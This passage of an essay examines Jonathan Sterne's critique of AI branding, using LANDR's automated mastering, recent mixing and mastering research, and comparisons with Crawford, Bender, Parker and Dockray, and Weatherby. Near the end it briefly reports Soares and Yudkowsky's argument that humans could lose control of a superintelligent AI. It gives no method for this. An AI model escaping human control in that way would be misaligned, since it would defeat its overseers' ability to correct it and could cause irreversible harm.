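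They argued that each condition was necessary but none was sufficient. LANDR's failure at mixing best supports the first condition, because the company had the same methods and investors as it had for mastering, but much less manageable data. The failure is weaker evidence for the other conditions, since the authors had no comparable case where only one of them was missing. It still counts against the idea that AI can take over any task as soon as the technology exists.

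### Automated mixing and mastering since 2021

The authors also inferred that mixing was "not the right kind of problem to address by machine learning", which now looks wrong. *Automatic Music Mixing using a Generative Model of Effect Embeddings* (Moliner, Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that mixes up to fourteen separate tracks without needing instrument labels.

Their program first describes each track's contents in numbers. It then refines random numbers, step by step, into a description of the effects each track should receive, taking all the tracks into account together. A second network applies those effects. A song can have many good mixes, and earlier systems tended to learn an average of them. This program can produce different mixes of the same song by starting from different random numbers.

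In a listening test with seven songs from different genres, the program's mixes came close to a human engineer's and sometimes surpassed them. But Moliner and colleagues had trained the program's largest version on about 20,000 professionally mixed songs, and they regrouped tracks in public datasets to make the songs comparable. As one would expect from the LANDR study, automated mixing still needed consistent data, but engineers found ways to produce it.

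Researchers have also made progress on mastering. *ITO-Master* (2025) describes software that imitates the mastering of another recording. Ten people with two to five years' experience in audio production judged its results closer to the reference recording than those of an older system, though their scores ranged from 0 to 100. *SonicMaster* (2025) describes a program that follows typed instructions such as "Make this audio brighter". In a listening test, people judged whether the change matched the instruction and which version they preferred. If such a program could follow an instruction to leave the bass solo alone, it would solve the problem Sterne had with LANDR.

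These systems are examples of mastering by machine learning in the engineering literature, so they weaken one of Sterne and Razlogova's reasons for suspecting that LANDR uses presets, though they don't show how LANDR itself works. Steinmetz and colleagues still see obstacles, including a shortage of good training data and artistic decisions that are hard to quantify. They also point out that researchers usually report a system's average performance, while a working engineer may care more about its worst failures. For example, a service could master most songs well but ruin one with a bass solo.

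There is little recent evidence about how AI mastering has affected engineers' work. In podcast interviews, one mastering engineer said he had lost work to LANDR and adapted, while another said AI mastering had not meaningfully affected his client work. In *How a Mastering Engineer Works With (and Without) AI*, Herstand interviewed Daniel Rowland, an audio engineer and vice president at LANDR. Rowland's career shows that engineering work and AI mastering can coexist, but he is one of the "interested parties" whose claims Sterne taught his students to interpret with care.

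Steinmetz and colleagues compare fears about AI to fears about drum machines in the 1980s, which did not fully replace drummers. But a drum machine does the job of one player, while the newest programs they discuss can generate a whole piece of music from a written description. With LANDR, somebody still had to record and mix the song first.

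## How Sterne's view compares with other humanities critics, and the objections to it

Sterne was one of many scholars in the humanities and social sciences who questioned how companies describe AI. Kate Crawford studies the resources and labor behind AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write and podcast against AI hype. James Parker, a legal scholar in Melbourne, and Sean Dockray, an artist and programmer, study machine listening, so their subject is closest to Sterne's.

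### What the name covers

Crawford wrote in *Atlas of AI* (2021) that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". She thinks it isn't artificial because it consists of minerals, fuel, human labor and data, and isn't intelligent because it can do nothing without extensive training or rules that people supply. Sterne called "AI" a brand, which leaves open what the technology can do, but Crawford denies that it is intelligent. Her reason doesn't show this, since a violinist also needs years of training.

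Bender (2026) argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that the term was marketing from the start. John McCarthy coined it in a funding proposal that he and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender says they wanted a label that would tie together diverse research problems, appeal to their funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. The label now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and write text. Bender thinks this breadth helps salespeople, because someone impressed by a fluent chatbot may also trust a program that supposedly recognizes criminals by their faces.

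Sterne's remark about branding doesn't explain how the brand works, but he and Razlogova had written in 2021 that Microsoft, Google and the MIT Media Lab had been renaming their machine learning work "artificial intelligence" since 2016. They based their claim that little else had changed on Sterne's informal conversations with people there.

Bender also says that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, while Sterne wrote that it sometimes refers to real ones. Both can be right, since technologies can be real even if they have little in common. Bender adds that these systems are all separate and purpose-built. This is true of a chess program and a face matcher, but a single chatbot can now translate a letter, write software and describe a photograph.

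Parker and Dockray write about machine listening rather than AI in general, and they are deliberately vague about what the machine is, suggesting that it might be a neural network, Google, computer science or capitalism. Machine Listening, the project they founded with Joel Stern, calls the technology a field of "knowledge-power", which roughly means that whoever classifies sounds gains power over the people who make them. One of their examples is ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that police use in more than a hundred American cities. If it mistakes a firework for a gunshot, officers may arrive expecting an armed suspect.

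### Whether human words mislead

Bender's main example of a misleading human metaphor is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected people who saw the rules to realize it understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender argues that people make sense of any text by imagining what its author meant, even when a program wrote it. A chatbot that calls itself "I" encourages this habit.

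This explains anthropomorphism better than anything Sterne wrote, at least for chatbots. He mostly studied programs that return a transcript or a mastered song and don't talk to the customer. With LANDR, the company itself made the human comparison. Its diagram of the process ended with software that "adjusts all the knobs", as a mastering engineer would.

The word "listening" has a similar history. Parker and Dockray report that Dan Ellis and Michael Casey discussed by email in 1994 what to call a research group at MIT. Ellis proposed "machine audition". Casey later recalled that he thought this might confuse people and that "hearing" sounded passive, so he suggested "machine listening" for its connotations of attention and intelligence. Critics of anthropomorphism worry about those same associations.

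Parker and Dockray nevertheless prefer "listening" to "hearing". They think that "machine hearing" makes the technology sound biological and politically neutral, while "listening" prompts people to ask who is listening and why. Sterne also kept the word "listening", though he doubted that it described the software. Readers who don't know this argument may still take the word literally.

### What to study, and who influenced whom

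Crawford and Vladan Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018) traces one product, the Amazon Echo speaker, back to the labor, data and planetary resources behind it. Sterne and Razlogova cited this work, and Sterne assigned it for the first class that had set readings in the outline for his second seminar on machine listening, *Critical Perspectives on Machine Listening* (2024). He also recommended the chapters on labor and classification from *Atlas of AI*. But his own studies focused more on the product and the people around it, and he didn't try to trace LANDR back to the mining of raw materials.

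Parker and Dockray probably influenced Sterne and were influenced in turn. Sterne assigned their history of machine listening for the same class and thanked Parker in the outline. Parker and Dockray had already cited Sterne's 2022 essay, along with their own earlier work, for the point that machine listening "isn't exactly listening". They also cited the 2021 LANDR study among works showing that such systems are often "little more than snake-oil". That is harsher than the study, which said that listeners may well hear LANDR's results as mastered.

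Their history covers the engineers' ambitions as well as the finished products. Google's AudioSet, for example, contains about two million ten-second clips from YouTube, which human annotators sorted into 632 types of sound. Google has not said who the annotators were or whether it paid them. Parker and Dockray show that engineers wanted to classify every kind of sound long before they had so much data. This partly supports the "will to datafy" that Sterne and Sawhney described, because it documents the wish separately from the technology.

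There is no comparable evidence that Sterne influenced Bender or Hanna, or that they influenced him. Neither is on his 2024 reading list. The three may agree partly because they read the same people, such as Safiya Noble, whose book on racism in search engines Sterne recommended and Bender discusses.

Sterne and Bender also differ in method. Bender quotes a line from her book with Hanna, "AI is always people", and gives examples such as the workers in India behind Amazon's supposedly automatic checkout. The line agrees with Sterne's warning against deanthropomorphization if it is taken as a reminder that people supply the data. But readers can't learn from it how much of a particular product is disguised labor. Sterne and Razlogova considered whether people were secretly doing LANDR's mastering and decided it was unlikely.

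Bender and Hanna also use ridicule. Their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, is named after a television comedy that made fun of bad films. Sterne allowed each of his students one "seek and destroy hermeneutic" per semester, presumably meaning a reading that aims only to demolish a text. He also encouraged them to play around with a machine learning system, for no credit. Ridicule can discredit an absurd advertisement, but it is a poor way to find out whether the product works.

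### Weatherby's objection

Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, thinks many critics of AI have made a basic mistake, which he called "remainder humanism" in a 2025 interview with Robin Manley about his book *Language Machines*. The critic concedes that machines can do something but insists that people do it "better or more truly". Each time the machines improve, the critic has to find something else that only people can do. In *Computation and its Connotations*, deontologistics quotes the book's description of a "moving yet allegedly bright line between human and machine".

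Weatherby thinks this approach could make no further progress once ChatGPT began to produce fluent language. He draws on structuralism, a theory in which a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the other words in the language. Language models learn such relations from huge amounts of text, so he regards their output as real language, though he doesn't conclude that the models are intelligent.

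Sterne says that Bender, one of his targets, retreated to the view that the essence of language is the speaker's intent. This isn't entirely fair to her argument about ELIZA, which is about how readers interpret text and doesn't depend on machines writing badly. The more fluent a chatbot becomes, the more easily its users will imagine a mind behind it.

The objection applies more clearly to teachers who set only the assignments that chatbots can't yet do. On his blog, ayjay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs called this a "pedagogy of the gaps", after the "God of the gaps" who explains only what science has not. He decided to assume that chatbots will be able to do any assignment, and to work out what teaching should be like once they can.

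Some of what Sterne wrote with Razlogova is remainder humanism, including their contrast between hearing music as music and hearing it as data, and their view that mixing didn't suit machine learning. They also argued that people keep changing categories such as genre and that machine learning can only react to these changes, which they saw as one more case of capitalism "failing to fully account for culture". But human listeners also have to catch up with new genres, so this argument separates people from machines less sharply than it seems to.

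But Sterne and Razlogova anticipated Weatherby's objection in the same article. One mastering engineer had said that no serious artist would hand over control to an algorithm. They replied that this romanticized the work, because engineers also master ringtones and subway announcements. They thought even comparing LANDR with a human engineer "cedes the terms of the argument to the company", though they made that comparison themselves when they sent Sterne's song to both.

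Weatherby's objection hardly applies to Sterne's later question about which people are inside machine listening systems, because Sterne didn't treat those people as a remainder, defined by what machines can't do. If a program relies on Stanford listeners' judgments of which instruments sound alike, it still relies on them even after it outperforms those listeners at the task. Engineers may eventually need fewer human judgments, but finding out requires examining the system, as Sterne recommended.

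### What AI's mathematical results change

A critic who calls AI a brand may seem to imply that it can't do much. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

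determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula adds or subtracts about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes a computer only a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, at least for a calculation that uses only additions and multiplications. As the table grows, the number of these operations needed is not bounded by any fixed power of the number of rows. Aaronson reported that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

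The proofs weaken any argument that AI can't do much because its name is marketing. There is no evidence that Sterne argued this way. Bender gives two reasons besides the name to doubt AI's capabilities. She says that companies extrapolate from scores on a limited set of test questions, and that language models may only be producing likely words while their testers see reasoning. The first point doesn't apply to a proof of an open problem, because the proof is itself an achievement and doesn't have to be inferred from test scores. The second point is weaker if producing likely words is enough to prove VP ≠ VNP, because we then learn little about a system's limits from describing it this way.

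Bender also quotes Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But nobody knew how to order a computer, step by step, to prove VP ≠ VNP. Bender is still right that success at one task doesn't make AI reliable at another. A system that proves theorems may be useless for deciding which families a social worker should visit.

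Sterne and Razlogova said that one of the "great conceits" of AI hype was the idea that machine learning could automate any intellectual or cultural task. This was the closest Sterne came to a claim about capability. A machine's proof of a theorem doesn't refute it, because even a hundred successes wouldn't show that every task can be automated. They also said that machine learning works only if its tasks are defined in a certain way. Mathematics fits this condition well because a program can check whether a proof is correct, while no program can settle whether a bass solo is too loud. But anyone who thought "intellectual" tasks were especially safe from automation was wrong.

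The results don't affect Sterne's claims about branding, since companies can use a correct proof in their advertising as easily as an empty promise. They also don't show who labeled the training data or how much those people earned. They do make it unlikely that a hidden person did the work, as a typist could with a transcript, because that person would have had to solve a problem that had been open for more than forty years. Language models still learn from text that people wrote, as Bender points out.

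Sterne's claims about ownership also stand, and may matter more if companies can do more with what they learn from people's voices. In *We Otter Not*, Sterne asked the 14 students in one of his seminars whether he could use the sound of their voices in a piece about Otter.ai, and six agreed. He concluded that Otter.ai would not have millions of voices if it had to ask for consent in the same way. This doesn't follow, because if the same share of five million users agreed, the company would still have more than two million voices. But the company should still ask, because some users would not agree, just as eight of the students did not.

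### Existing systems and forecasts

Sterne told his 2024 seminar that it would focus on "actually-existing sonic AI systems rather than prognostications". He made this decision for only one course, but there is a good case for it. Students can try an existing system, interview its users and discover that they were wrong about it. Many forecasts come from people who profit if others believe them. LANDR's co-founder Justin Evans told Sterne and Razlogova that "all music will be in the big data cloud eventually". They replied that much historical, non-Western and unlicensed music would stay outside it. They also thought talk of inevitability hides the choices companies make.

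One weakness of the approach is that its findings go out of date. Sterne and Razlogova wrote in 2021 that AI composition had not happened on a large commercial scale, which is no longer true. Forecasting is also hard to avoid altogether, and their judgment about mixing was in effect a forecast that failed. Parker (2025) forecasts openly in *The Planetization of Machine Listening*. He thinks it extremely likely that machine listening will keep expanding in ecology, where conservationists use it to monitor wildlife, and he warns that the result would conflict with democratic accountability. His forecast, which gives people time to object, rests partly on current incentives such as the push for markets in biodiversity.

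People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI raise a more serious objection, that waiting to study systems until they are deployed can be too late. LANDR began selling automated mastering in 2014, and Sterne and Razlogova published their first study of it, *Machine Learning in Context, or Learning from LANDR*, in 2019. The five-year delay did little harm, because a musician who dislikes a master can make another one. A delay would matter a great deal if a system could do irreversible damage in its first week. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would be such a system, because its makers would get no second attempt if they lost control of it.

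This is a strong reason not to ignore forecasts, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast is right. It is also compatible with studying existing systems, because a model that a company is still testing already exists, and researchers can look for dangerous behavior in it before customers can use it. Outside scholars such as Sterne, who couldn't find out how LANDR's software worked, would need much better access to do this.

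Other critics have openly rejected the focus on catastrophe. In May 2023, AI experts signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie replied that worrying about a rogue superintelligence could distract people from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They added that work on these problems could also reduce the longer-term risks, which would make the two concerns less opposed than the title suggests.

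In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted. Bender's encyclopedia article cites work that traces the goal of artificial general intelligence to ideologies with roots in eugenics. This history may explain why some people find the goal attractive, but it can't show whether a future system would be controllable. Weatherby calls the emergence of superintelligence "an event that is not occurring", which leaves open whether it will occur later.

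Sterne doesn't seem to have discussed catastrophic AI risk. The 2024 outline never mentions it, although he called the first class "AI in the cascade of human crises". "Prognostications" could cover predictions of disaster as well as profit, but he didn't say which he meant. He may have thought the risk was hype, left it to other specialists, or planned to address it in *The Sound of AI*. The fact that Richards also works at McGill doesn't show that Sterne agreed with him.
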